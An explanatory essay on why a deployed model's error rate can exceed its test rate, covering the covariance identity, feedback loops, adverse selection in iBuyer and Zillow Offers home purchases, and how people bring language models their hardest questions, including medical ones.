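# Deployment that concentrates use where a model is weakest

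## Why a model's error rate depends on where it is used

A machine-learning model is a program, fitted to examples, that turns an input, such as a loan application or a recording of speech, into an output, such as a risk score or a transcript. Its developers measure its error rate as the share of test inputs it gets wrong, so the rate is an average over whatever inputs the testers collected. Once the model is in use, other people choose its inputs. If they give it more of the kinds it handles badly, its error rate rises even though the model hasn't changed. Sometimes the deployment itself causes this, because the model's availability or its own decisions bring it more difficult cases. If the developers later train the model on data collected during use, its earlier outputs can also affect what it learns.

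### An average over a mix of inputs

The *input distribution* is how often each kind of case reaches the model, in testing or in use. A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, fixes one such distribution, usually without anyone having chosen it. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark score as an average over difficulty levels, weighted by the number of questions at each level. Sun, Yu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 popular benchmarks from the results of models of differing ability. In ten of the benchmarks, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to spread evenly over it. An even spread is only a neutral yardstick, as they acknowledge, and a real workload may not be evenly spread.

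*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto the 1,016 occupations of the US labour market. The benchmarks test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The benchmarks lean heavily towards programming, while employment and economic value are concentrated in other kinds of work.

A model's error rate depends on where it is used because models have *failure regions*, sets of inputs on which the error rate is well above the average. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, cites 2021 measurements in which leading speech recognisers got 4% of words wrong for American accents and between 11% and 55% for Indian ones. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that errors on speech mixing English and Yoruba rose steadily with the share of Yoruba.

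A failure region can also be very small and look arbitrary. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) replaced the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems with blanks and generated roughly 100,000 versions of each problem. In one problem, a juggler has some number of balls, a fraction of them golf balls and a fraction of those blue. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b repeatedly got the multiplication wrong when the blue fraction was two-sevenths, and that value accounted for about 82% of its failures on the problem. In two other pairings of model and problem, single values accounted for 86% and 81% of failures. Failures became more concentrated when the researchers took a majority vote over repeated attempts, which filters out random errors. So a model can score above 99.9% on a test and still fail often for a user whose work happens to involve a number it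 handles badly.

### The right answer and the recorded one

Counting a model's errors requires answers to compare its outputs with. The correct answers are called *ground truth*, which *Algebraic Ground Truth Inference* (2020) describes as the correct decisions the algorithm should have made on a given sample. Developers often have no access to ground truth and instead have *recorded labels*, the answers that some person or process wrote down.

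Recorded outcomes can differ systematically from actual ones. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, give the example of software that scores defendants' risk of committing another crime, with arrests standing in for crimes. If police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for certain crimes, arrest records misstate how the groups differ, and an error rate computed from those records measures how well the scores predict arrests rather than crimes. The distinction matters more after *retraining* (fitting the model again on data gathered since its deployment), because the retrained model learns to reproduce the errors in the records.

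### The covariance identity

Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when the mix of inputs changes between testing and use but the relation between an input and its right answer stays the same (a "covariate" is an input variable). *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ demographically, although the same symptoms indicate the same diseases at every hospital.

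Let $P(x)$ be the share of test inputs of kind $x$, $Q(x)$ the share of that kind in use, and $e(x)$ the model's error rate on it. The *density ratio*

$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

is how much more common the kind is in use than in the test data. The error rate in testing is the average of $e$ with weights $P$, written $\mathbb{E}_P[e]$. The error rate in use has weights $Q$ instead, and since $Q(x) = w(x)P(x)$,

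$$\mathbb{E}_Q[e] = \sum_x Q(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,w(x)\,e(x) = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,e].$$

*Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) proves this step for people who change their characteristics in response to a model, and calls it a classic trick. One more fact finishes the derivation. The average of $w$ over the test data is $\sum_x P(x)\,Q(x)/P(x) = \sum_x Q(x) = 1$, so multiplying by it changes nothing, and

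$$\mathbb{E}_Q[e] - \mathbb{E}_P[e] = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,e] - \mathbb{E}_P[w]\,\mathbb{E}_P[e] = \operatorname{Cov}_P(w, e).$$

Error in use minus error in testing equals the covariance, under the test distribution, of the density ratio and the error rate. Deployment concentrates use where the model is weakest exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that the two quantities tend to be above their averages together. The formula holds only if every kind of input that occurs in use had some chance of appearing in the test. For inputs that had no chance, the density ratio is undefined and nobody has measured the error rate.

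A worked example makes the size of the effect plain. Say that 90% of test inputs are easy, with a 3% error rate, and 10% are hard, with a 30% error rate. The test average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7%. If use splits evenly between easy and hard, the average becomes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 30 = 16.5%, with the model unchanged. The covariance gives the same difference:

| Inputs | Share in testing | Share in use | $w$ | $e$ | Share in testing × ($w$ − 1) × ($e$ − 5.7) |
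|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 50% | 0.556 | 3% | 0.9 × (−0.444) × (−2.7) = 1.08 |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 5 | 30% | 0.1 × 4 × 24.3 = 9.72 |

The two contributions add up to 10.8 percentage points, which is 16.5 minus 5.7. Most of it comes from the hard inputs, which are five times as common in deployment as in the test.

The same change can lead a buyer who relies on test results to choose the model that makes more errors in use. A rival model with an error rate of 5% on easy inputs and 15% on hard ones would have a slightly higher error rate than the first model in testing (6.0% against 5.7%) but a much lower one in use (10% against 16.5%).

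Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, traces a version of the identity to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954 and stresses that it is pure algebra, with no probabilistic assumption. Meng writes the covariance as the product of the correlation and the two standard deviations. In the example, the correlation is 1, the standard deviation of $w$ is 1.33 and that of $e$ is 8.1 points, so the product is again 10.8. A change in the mix therefore can't hurt if the model errs equally often everywhere, because $e$ then has no spread. Even a large change barely moves the average if it is unrelated to difficulty, because the correlation is then near zero.

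Meng was writing about surveys, where the "mix" is the set of people who answer. In data from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a survey and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. Even a correlation that small makes an estimate from 2.3 million answers no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400. Likewise, a larger test set makes the estimate of the test average more precise but does not bring that average closer to the average in use.

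### Who or what changed the mix

The identity holds whatever caused the inputs to change, but the cause affects what happens next. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, distinguish *endogenous* shift, a change in the data caused by deploying the model, from *exogenous* shift, a change that would have happened anyway. When a flu season brings older patients to a clinic, the shift is exogenous to the clinic's diagnostic software. If having the software leads doctors to give it only the cases that puzzle them, the shift is endogenous.

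Lee and Zrnic argue that real shifts are rarely purely endogenous or purely exogenous, and they model the data at each moment as a mixture of a part that responds to the model and a part that drifts by itself. Comparing the inputs before and after launch shows only the total change, and separating the two parts requires some idea of what would have happened without the launch. An exogenous shift would have happened whichever model was in use, whereas replacing the model can cause a new endogenous shift. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, warn that deploying a decision tool can change practice and so produce dangerous feedback loops, with predictive policing as their example.

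### Inputs that move and outputs that come back

A model's inputs can shift towards those it fails on, and its outputs can change the data its developers later use to train or evaluate it. These two processes often occur together, but either can occur alone.

A model's inputs can shift without any feedback from its outputs. Suppose a company never retrains its speech recogniser and nobody keeps the recordings. If many people with accents it handles badly start using it, the error rate rises by the covariance. The damage does not compound, because no output reaches a training set.

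Outputs can also change later data while the inputs stay where they were. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses language models, which predict the next word or word fragment from the text so far, when each new model trains partly on text that earlier models wrote. In the idealised version each new model exactly reproduces the patterns in its training data, so the earlier models' habits pass into it. How often each context occurs makes no difference, provided every relevant context still occurs. Nobody has to bring the model harder questions for its outputs to alter its successors. (A fairly small amount of real text is enough to stabilise the process.)

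Retraining alone does not create a feedback loop. Pagan and colleagues point out that if new cases enter the training data whether or not the system acted on them, the model's decisions do not affect what it learns. They distinguish five ways a decision can feed back, by changing who turns up, what those people are like, how the system measures them, what happens to them, or which cases enter the training data.

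In one of their examples, the two processes interact in a less obvious way. Voice assistants serve non-native speakers worse than native ones, so some non-native speakers may stop using them. The model is then retrained on data from the people who remain, and becomes even less accurate for those who left. With the numbers used above, if half of the hard inputs disappear, the average error rate in use falls from 5.7% to 4.4%, and the covariance is negative. Anyone tracking the average would conclude that the product had improved, even though it had become less able to serve everyone.

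That is a case of *self-reinforcing misalignment*, a gap between a system's intended and actual target that widens because the system's outputs supply its data. The maker intends the assistant to understand everyone who might speak to it, but the data makes its actual target the speech of those who kept using it. Each round of poor service followed by retraining widens the gap. A risk score trained once on biased arrest records is also misaligned, but not in a self-reinforcing way, because its gap stays the same size until decisions based on it influence new records.

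Feedback can also close a gap, so knowing that a feedback loop exists is not enough to predict whether the gap will grow or shrink. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system that initially underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the system updated its measurements based on how users responded to its recommendations, the underestimate shrank, and after 50,000 steps it had almost disappeared.

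### When the error rates themselves change

The main limit of the covariance identity is that it takes $e(x)$ as fixed. A drop in performance may not come only from a change in the mix of inputs. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) consider a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Maryland might have more of the kinds of people for whom the model already predicted poorly, or people with the same features might be more or less likely to have work there. Only the first of these is covariate shift. Their method separates the two by comparing error rates only over kinds of people common in both states.

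A deployed model can also change how likely an outcome is for a given $x$. Pagan and colleagues describe a lender that grants a loan to an applicant with a high predicted risk, but at a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The applicant's details $x$ are the same as before, but the prediction has affected the outcome. The error rate for such applicants can rise or fall as a result.

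Evolutionary biology has the fuller accounting. The Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequencies, contains the same covariance plus a second term for values that change along the way. (*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to traits that language models pick up by accident in the later stages of training.) In the form that Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives, and with error rates as the values, it reads

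$$\mathbb{E}_Q[e'] - \mathbb{E}_P[e] = \operatorname{Cov}_P(w, e) + \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\Delta e],$$

where $e'$ is the error rate after deployment and $\Delta e = e' - e$. If deployment also pushes the error rate on hard inputs from 30% to 40%, the second term adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, and the error rate in use is 21.5%, not the 16.5% that the covariance alone would predict. Test data from before the launch cannot supply that second term. Estimating it takes an account of how outcomes respond to the model, which researchers on performative prediction write as a distribution map, the function from a deployed model to the data that results.

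## Selection by the model's own scores and by people who profit from its errors

A model can be wrong more often on the cases where it is used than it was in testing, even if the world has not changed. This happens when an organisation acts only on the cases with the highest scores, because high scores tend to be overestimates. It also happens when the people on the other side of a deal have information the model lacks and accept its offers only when its errors favour them.

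### The top of a noisy ranking

Suppose a model scores cases from two equally large groups. Every case has a true value of 0, and its score is that value plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 3 in the other. The model is unbiased in both groups, since its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. An organisation then acts on every case that scores above 3. In the quieter group that is three standard deviations above the average, and only 0.135% of cases exceed it. In the noisier group it is one standard deviation above the average, and 15.87% exceed it. The noisier group therefore supplies

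$$\frac{15.87}{15.87 + 0.135} \approx 99\%$$

of the cases the organisation acts on, although it makes up half of the population. The stricter the cut-off, the worse the problem:

| Cut-off | Share of all cases above it | Share of those from the noisier group | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 26% | 70% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 14% | 92% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 8% | 99% | 4.6 |

Selecting by score changes the mix of groups and also picks out, within each group, the cases with the largest upward errors. Ignoring its sign, the average error is 0.8 in the quieter group, 2.4 in the noisier one and 1.6 overall. If the organisation had drawn cases at random from a mix that was 99% noisy, the average error would have been 2.4, but among the cases selected by score it is 4.6. In the Price equation, with the two groups as the kinds of input, the covariance adds 0.8 to the overall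 average of 1.6 and the second term adds 2.2. An auditor who tested the model on a random sample of the noisier group would miss almost half of the error among the selected cases.

Overestimates are concentrated at the top of a ranking even if every score is equally noisy. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good options, each scored with noise of standard deviation 1, will overestimate it by 2.5 on average. With 1,000 options, the average overestimate is 3.2.

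In practice true values differ, so a high score is some evidence of a high value. How much evidence depends on the noise. If true values $v$ follow a normal distribution around 0 with variance $\tau^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate of the value behind a score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, s.$$

With $\tau = 1$, a score of 3 implies an expected value of 1.5 in the quieter group and only 0.3 in the noisier one. Ranking by these corrected values reverses the selection, and about 99% of the cases with a corrected value above 1 come from the quieter group. An organisation that knows where its model is noisy can therefore avoid acting there. But it needs an estimate of the noise for each kind of case, so it cannot correct the scores in a failure region that nobody has noticed.

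Economists know this problem from auctions, where they call it the *winner's curse*. If an item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much, the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is probably too high. A careful bidder allows for this by bidding less. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses published laboratory experiments to reconstruct how far people stray from the theoretically best bid. In sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays their own bid, the average deviation was about 25% of the average best bid when bidders knew what the item was worth to them, and about 48% when the item had a common, unknown value. These figures come from published summary statistics, and the researchers use them only to rank the auctions by difficulty. They also tested five language models, all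 since superseded. In all five, as in people, the winner's curse was stronger when winners paid their own bid than when they paid the second-highest.

### Sellers who know more than the algorithm

A ranking can select a model's errors even when nobody knows the model is wrong. *Adverse selection* involves people who know about the errors, or at least have better information than the model. The people who seek or accept a decision are then disproportionately those for whom the decision-maker errs against its own interests.

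Suppose a company buys houses using an algorithm whose estimates are equally likely to be 10% too high or 10% too low. The estimates are right on average, and the company offers 95% of each one to leave itself a margin. Its offers are therefore either 104.5% (0.95 × 110%) or 85.5% (0.95 × 90%) of a house's true value. If the owners know the true value and can wait, they accept the high offers and refuse the low ones. The average offer is 95% of true value, but the company pays 104.5% for every house it buys.

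Adverse selection also concentrates purchases where the algorithm is weakest. Suppose the algorithm values half of all houses to within 2% and the other half to within 10%. The company's offers on the easily valued houses are 96.9% or 93.1% of true value, and patient owners refuse both. The company therefore buys from patient owners only houses that the algorithm values badly.

Such a company can survive only if some owners will take less than their house is worth in return for a quick sale. Suppose that hurried owners accept anything above 85% of true value. On the houses with 10% errors, they accept both offers, and the company makes an average of 5% on them. It loses 4.5% on each house it buys from a patient owner, but only half of those owners accept. If $h$ is the share of owners in a hurry, the expected profit per offer is

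$$0.05h - 0.045 \times \frac{1-h}{2},$$

which is positive only if $h$ is above about 31%. Lower offers are not an easy way out. If the company offers 90% of its estimate, the offers become 99% and 81% of true value. Patient owners now refuse both, but hurried owners refuse the lower one as well, and the company makes 1% on half as many of them.

### What iBuyers bought

*iBuyers* are companies, such as Opendoor and Offerpad, that use automated valuations to make cash offers for homes within hours, then resell the homes. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied them in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, using property records and sales listings from 2013 to 2018 for Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a county near Atlanta. The records included more than 6,000 iBuyer purchases and sales. In Phoenix, iBuyers' market share grew from roughly 1% in 2015 to about 6% by 2018.

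They paid about 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes in the same postcode and quarter, a discount of about $9,000 on an average house. They then sold for about 1.6% more than other sellers did. This gave them a gross margin of around 5%, before operating costs and the fees they charged sellers. A margin that small leaves little room for valuation errors.

To see whether iBuyers avoided homes that an algorithm would misprice, Buchak and colleagues fitted a simple pricing formula to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed. They measured how far each sale price fell from the formula and identified features that went with large errors, such as a large plot. For each 10-percentage-point increase in predicted error, the chance that an iBuyer bought the home was 0.79 percentage points lower. That drop is larger than the average chance over the period, about 0.6%, which is possible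 because they fitted a straight line. Even in areas where they were active, iBuyers bought none of the hardest-to-price quarter of homes. They also avoided homes with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months.

iBuyers earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price homes they did buy. This fits adverse selection better than the possibility that they avoid such homes because they dislike uncertainty, since random errors mostly cancel out across thousands of purchases and should not lower the average return. Buchak and colleagues also infer that other buyers use information the algorithms lack, because visible features, location and date explained over 80% of the variation in the prices of iBuyer transactions but 68% in others. This evidence is weaker, as the gap could also arise because iBuyers choose more standardised homes.

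To measure how much adverse selection matters, the economists built a *structural model*, a set of equations for how owners, buyers and iBuyers behave, fitted to the 2018 market. In the model, half of the sellers are patient and half are in a hurry. Some houses have a hidden defect that the owner knows about and an ordinary buyer would find on inspection. The iBuyer closes in 15 days and sees only an imperfect signal of the defect. In the best-fitting version, the hidden defect costs $1,490 and the signal is wrong 0.3% of the time, so the iBuyers' technology is very accurate for the homes they choose.

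The economists then changed one feature at a time. If the signal carried no information, the iBuyers' market share would fall from about 5% to just above 1%. Their share would fall to almost nothing if they took 90 days to close, because hurried sellers would gain nothing by using them. An intermediary as accurate as an iBuyer but 10 days slower would also get less than 1% of the market. iBuyers must value houses quickly to attract sellers, and that speed leaves them less informed than the sellers.

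Very fast markets are also dangerous for iBuyers. When the economists raised the speed of ordinary sales so that a typical house sold in about 30 days, the iBuyers' share fell close to zero. About 80% of the houses they bought after a good signal had the hidden defect. Owners of sound houses could sell at full price almost as fast, so mostly owners of defective houses were still interested in selling to an iBuyer.

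The structural model assumes that sellers have private information, so it can estimate the effect of adverse selection but cannot prove that it occurs. The model passed one check. It implies that house prices rise by about 1.6% for each percentage point of market share that iBuyers gain...

or so the economists report, against a measured 1.4%. But the figures they derive this from, a 0.8% rise in prices for a market share of 4.88%, work out at only about 0.16%, so the check is less reassuring than it looks. The structural model also predicts a much smaller rise in quick sales than they found in the data.

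### Why Zillow Offers lost money

Zillow, best known for its estimates of home values, began buying homes in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers and announced in November 2021 that it would close the service. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of that year and sold only 3,032. Its purchases made up about a third of the iBuyer total, which *iBuyer Market Share Rockets to New High* (2021) puts at around 28,000, nearly double the previous quarter's. Zillow Group (2021) reported $3.76 billion of inventory on its balance sheet, up from $491 million nine months earlier.

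In its announcement, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It predicted a further $240 million to $265 million of losses, mainly on homes it had yet to take over. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in that quarter and, as Zillow Group later reported, $881 million over the year. Overpayment explains only part of these losses, because the division also had running costs and had lost $254 million in the first nine months of 2020.

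Zillow blamed its forecasts. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors, as Inman (2021) reported. But two kinds of error could have produced the loss. Write the overestimate on house $i$ as $m + u_i$, where $m$ is an error common to the whole market and $u_i$ is specific to the house. The average overestimate on the homes the company buys is

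$$m + \mathbb{E}[u_i \mid \text{the owner accepts}].$$

If the market slows unexpectedly, $m$ is positive and the company overpays even if owners accept at random. Adverse selection makes the second term positive even if the company forecasts the market perfectly.

Market-wide error clearly contributed to Zillow's results. On the earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) told investors that it had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on its homes. Instead it made 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth. Adverse selection only pushes returns down, so it can't explain the unexpectedly good quarter. The finance chief, Allen Parker, said the forecasts had lagged behind surging prices, and then price growth had slowed sharply.

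The evidence for adverse selection is less direct. A business-school case by Lichtendahl and Boatright (2022), *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, lists it as one possible reason Zillow Offers failed. Buchak and colleagues argue that conditions in 2021 favored it. In June 2021, the typical home found a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. Their structural model predicts that iBuyers attract mostly bad houses in such a fast market. They note that other iBuyers seem to have cut their purchases in late 2021 while Zillow kept expanding, but they decline to speculate about why. Kahn (2021), in *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, reported on a Bank of America review of more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and put up for sale. The overpayment varied by city, which rules out a single national error,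 but local forecasting errors could explain it as easily as better-informed sellers could.

The two explanations can also reinforce each other. In the earlier example, patient owners refuse every offer on houses that the algorithm values to within 2%. If the algorithm starts to overvalue the whole market by 5%, its higher offer on these houses rises from 96.9% to 101.7% of true value, and patient owners start to accept. They need only a fair idea of what their house would fetch today, not secret knowledge about it. When the algorithm undervalues the market, they refuse. The company therefore buys few homes when its forecasts are too low and many when they are too high, so it loses money even if its forecasting errors cancel out over time.

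Managers may have caused some of the overpayment. A shareholder lawsuit alleges that Zillow, trying to catch up with competitors, let purchasing managers raise the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and that its purchases then more than doubled in a quarter. Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026) to its appeal to the US Supreme Court includes a court's summary of these allegations. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes the adjustments as meant to improve accuracy. The lower courts have allowed shareholders to sue as a group but have not decided whether the allegations are true. If they are, part of the loss came from a decision to pay more than the algorithm recommended, so that part is not evidence about the algorithm.

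Zillow was in a position to separate market-wide error from adverse selection by comparing its valuations with the eventual sale prices of the homes it bought and the homes it didn't. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted it, and many of the others presumably sold to someone else at a price on public record. If Zillow overvalued both groups of homes equally, the error was market-wide. If it overvalued the homes it bought by more, owners had selected against it. Zillow's reported losses cover only the homes it bought, so they don't show how much each explanation contributed.

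### Firms that avoid their weak spots

The iBuyer study is also evidence against the idea that deployment naturally concentrates use where a model is weakest. iBuyers bought no homes in the hardest-to-price quarter of the market, so the density ratio there was zero, and the covariance between use and error across kinds of house was negative. Because iBuyers bore the cost of their own pricing errors, the threat of adverse selection led them to avoid the homes their models priced badly.

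This protection covers only the weaknesses a company can see in its data. iBuyers could avoid large plots, but an algorithm with no data on bad smells or noisy neighbours can't avoid the houses that have them. Owners can still select against a company within the kinds of house it is willing to buy. Zillow also bore its own losses, yet it kept expanding until they were very large.

Many organisations that deploy models lose little when the models make errors. If a hospital's software misses a disease, the patient suffers most of the harm, and the vendor may never hear of it. Such organisations have little or no incentive to avoid difficult cases, as iBuyers avoided difficult houses. But avoiding difficult cases can also hurt the people the model would have served. Buchak and colleagues point out that iBuyers offered quick sales mainly to owners who could already sell fairly quickly, and not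 to those who most needed the help. The same trade-off arises when a model abstains from deciding cases it is unsure about.

### Changing the inputs

An owner who accepts an inflated offer leaves the house unchanged, but other people change the model's inputs. In *strategic classification*, a special case of performative prediction, people who know something about a decision rule alter their own characteristics to get a better result. In fraud, they misreport those characteristics.

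Suppose buyers have always paid about $15,000 more for a house with a finished basement, and the algorithm has learned to add that amount. The company offers 95% of the algorithm's valuation, so the owner of a $200,000 house would be offered $190,000 and would refuse. But if the owner spends $3,000 on cheap panelling and carpet that add only $2,000 to what a buyer would pay, the algorithm values the house at $215,000 and the company offers $204,250. After paying for the work, the owner keeps $201,250, which is $1,250 more than an ordinary sale of the original house would have brought. The company has paid $2,250 too much for a house now worth $202,000.

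Gaming can create new errors, whereas adverse selection exploits errors the algorithm was already making. The algorithm was accurate about finished basements until owners had a reason to fake them. Gaming also brings in more of these houses, since this owner would not otherwise have sold to the company, so their share and the error on them rise together.

An owner games the algorithm by making a change that raises its estimate by more than it raises the home's value. Mending a leaking roof to get a better offer changes both the input and the true value, so the algorithm may be just as accurate as before.

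If owners are only selecting among offers, the overvalued houses resemble houses already in the test data, so the company could in principle use its records to measure its error on them and lower its offers. But reweighting old sales can't reveal the effect of gaming, because in those sales a finished basement really was worth $15,000.

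## People who turn to a model where it is least reliable

A house seller can profit from a pricing algorithm by knowing things that its data leave out. Many users of language models are in the opposite position. They ask because they know too little, so they may bring a model the questions it answers worst, without anyone trying to exploit it. The argument has three premises:

1. People delegate tasks that they can't do themselves, or whose results they can't check.
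2. Those tasks are often harder for the model too.
3. Errors on those tasks put users off less, because users miss them or forgive them.

If all three hold, people keep using the model where errors are common, and the covariance between use and error is positive. Showing this in a real system requires measuring both a higher error rate on some kind of input and a higher share of use for that same kind. Much of the research measures only the error rate.

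### What people delegate

AI companies have the best records of what people delegate. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) classified conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from November 2025. According to The Decoder, they used a million chats and a million transcripts from the interface that businesses mostly use. The tasks required more education than work in the economy as a whole, which fits the first premise if people delegate what they find hard. But the education level of Claude's answers tended to match that of the user's messages, which suggests that demanding requests came mostly from people qualified to make them.

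About a third of the chats were about computing and mathematics, mostly coding. The most common task was fixing errors in software, and a programmer can often check a fix by running the program. Across US states, the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use per person. Much of the heaviest use therefore seems to come from people working in their own field, which counts against the first premise.

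Students fit this pattern better, since they are working on things they haven't yet mastered. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Schoolwork was the main use for most of these users in two-thirds of countries, and it was more common in poorer ones.

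Patients are another example, because few can diagnose themselves or check a diagnosis. According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, OpenAI says about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, ask a health question each week. A review of research on health chatbots, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found surveys in which people were very willing to use chatbots for self-diagnosis. In experiments, however, people said they were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's. Both findings rely largely on what people said they would do.

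Appel and colleagues' data partly support the second premise. Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Claude also judged success by reading the transcripts, so an error that neither the user nor Claude noticed probably counted as a success. If such errors are more common on hard tasks, the true decline is steeper than the measured one.

Tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for models. Researchers call this mismatch the *jagged frontier*. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of systems that can summarise vast amounts of text and use dozens of languages, yet fail to count the letters in common words. Someone who asks a model to summarise a long text but counts letters themselves is using the model where it is strong.

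In the Claude data, people disproportionately use the model for tasks that require more education, and it fails more often on tasks that take longer. Because education and time are different scales, establishing a positive covariance between use and failure would require showing that long tasks are also over-represented in use.

### Whether people forgive errors on hard tasks

Anthis and colleagues tested part of the third premise in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses. Each of 577 US adults watched an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from a written description. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

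The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. After each bid, the computer drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price (not the bid) and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best to bid exactly what they think the chance is worth, since a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks losing the tool at a price they would have accepted. The bid therefore measures how much someone is willing to rely on the tool.

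| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More errors reduce use | Supported: average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors |
| Errors on easy tasks reduce use more than errors on hard tasks | Not supported: 23 cents against 25 (p = 0.16) |
| The effect of difficulty is larger after several errors | Not supported |
| Errors on easy tasks reduce use at least as much as two additional errors on hard tasks, within 5 cents | Supported for three easy errors against five hard ones, but not for one against three |

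The second hypothesis matters most here. If people forgave errors on hard tasks, participants who had seen such errors should have bid clearly more than those who had seen errors on easy tasks, but they didn't. Two other results hint at forgiveness. Errors on hard tasks lowered people's stated expectations of AI less than errors on easy tasks did. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues also found that participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid more after five hard-task errors than after five easy-task ones.

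The first result supports the argument more than it seems to, because demand fell much less than reliability did. With a 50-cent reward, a tool that fails one time in ten is worth up to 45 cents per use, and one that fails half the time is worth up to 25 cents. The average bid fell by only 6 cents, compared with this 20-cent drop in value. The comparison is rough, because participants wrote their own instructions for the tool and may have allowed for their own mistakes and effort.

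The experiment couldn't test whether people miss errors on hard tasks, because participants saw every failure and then learned the error rate. The bids are also averages over new diagrams of mixed difficulty, so they don't show whether people who had seen the tool fail on complex diagrams went on to use it mainly for simple ones.

Tolerance for errors may depend on the setting as well as on difficulty. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) surveyed people in four English-speaking countries in September 2024. Of the 170 who answered about both settings, 24% called accuracy extremely important in AI tools they used for work, and 9% said the same of tools in their personal lives. These are stated attitudes, and "personal life" includes uses as different as choosing a film and asking about chest pain.

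### Medical questions from the public

The best evidence that people miss errors comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

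When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Using a chatbot made no significant difference to participants' choice of action.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below what they had achieved alone. Part of this drop came from what users told them. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. Users supplied more symptoms later in 7 of those 16. Wording also mattered, as when two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark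 room.

The rest of the loss came when participants had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants were therefore hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

A lack of medical knowledge can thus give people a reason to ask, make their questions harder to answer, and hide the errors in the replies. A much smaller test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave mixed results on whether laypeople miss errors. Ten laypeople and five doctors rated chatbot answers to questions that patients might ask. Laypeople trusted Gemini's answers more when doctors judged them more accurate, but they found ChatGPT's more accurate answers harder to understand.

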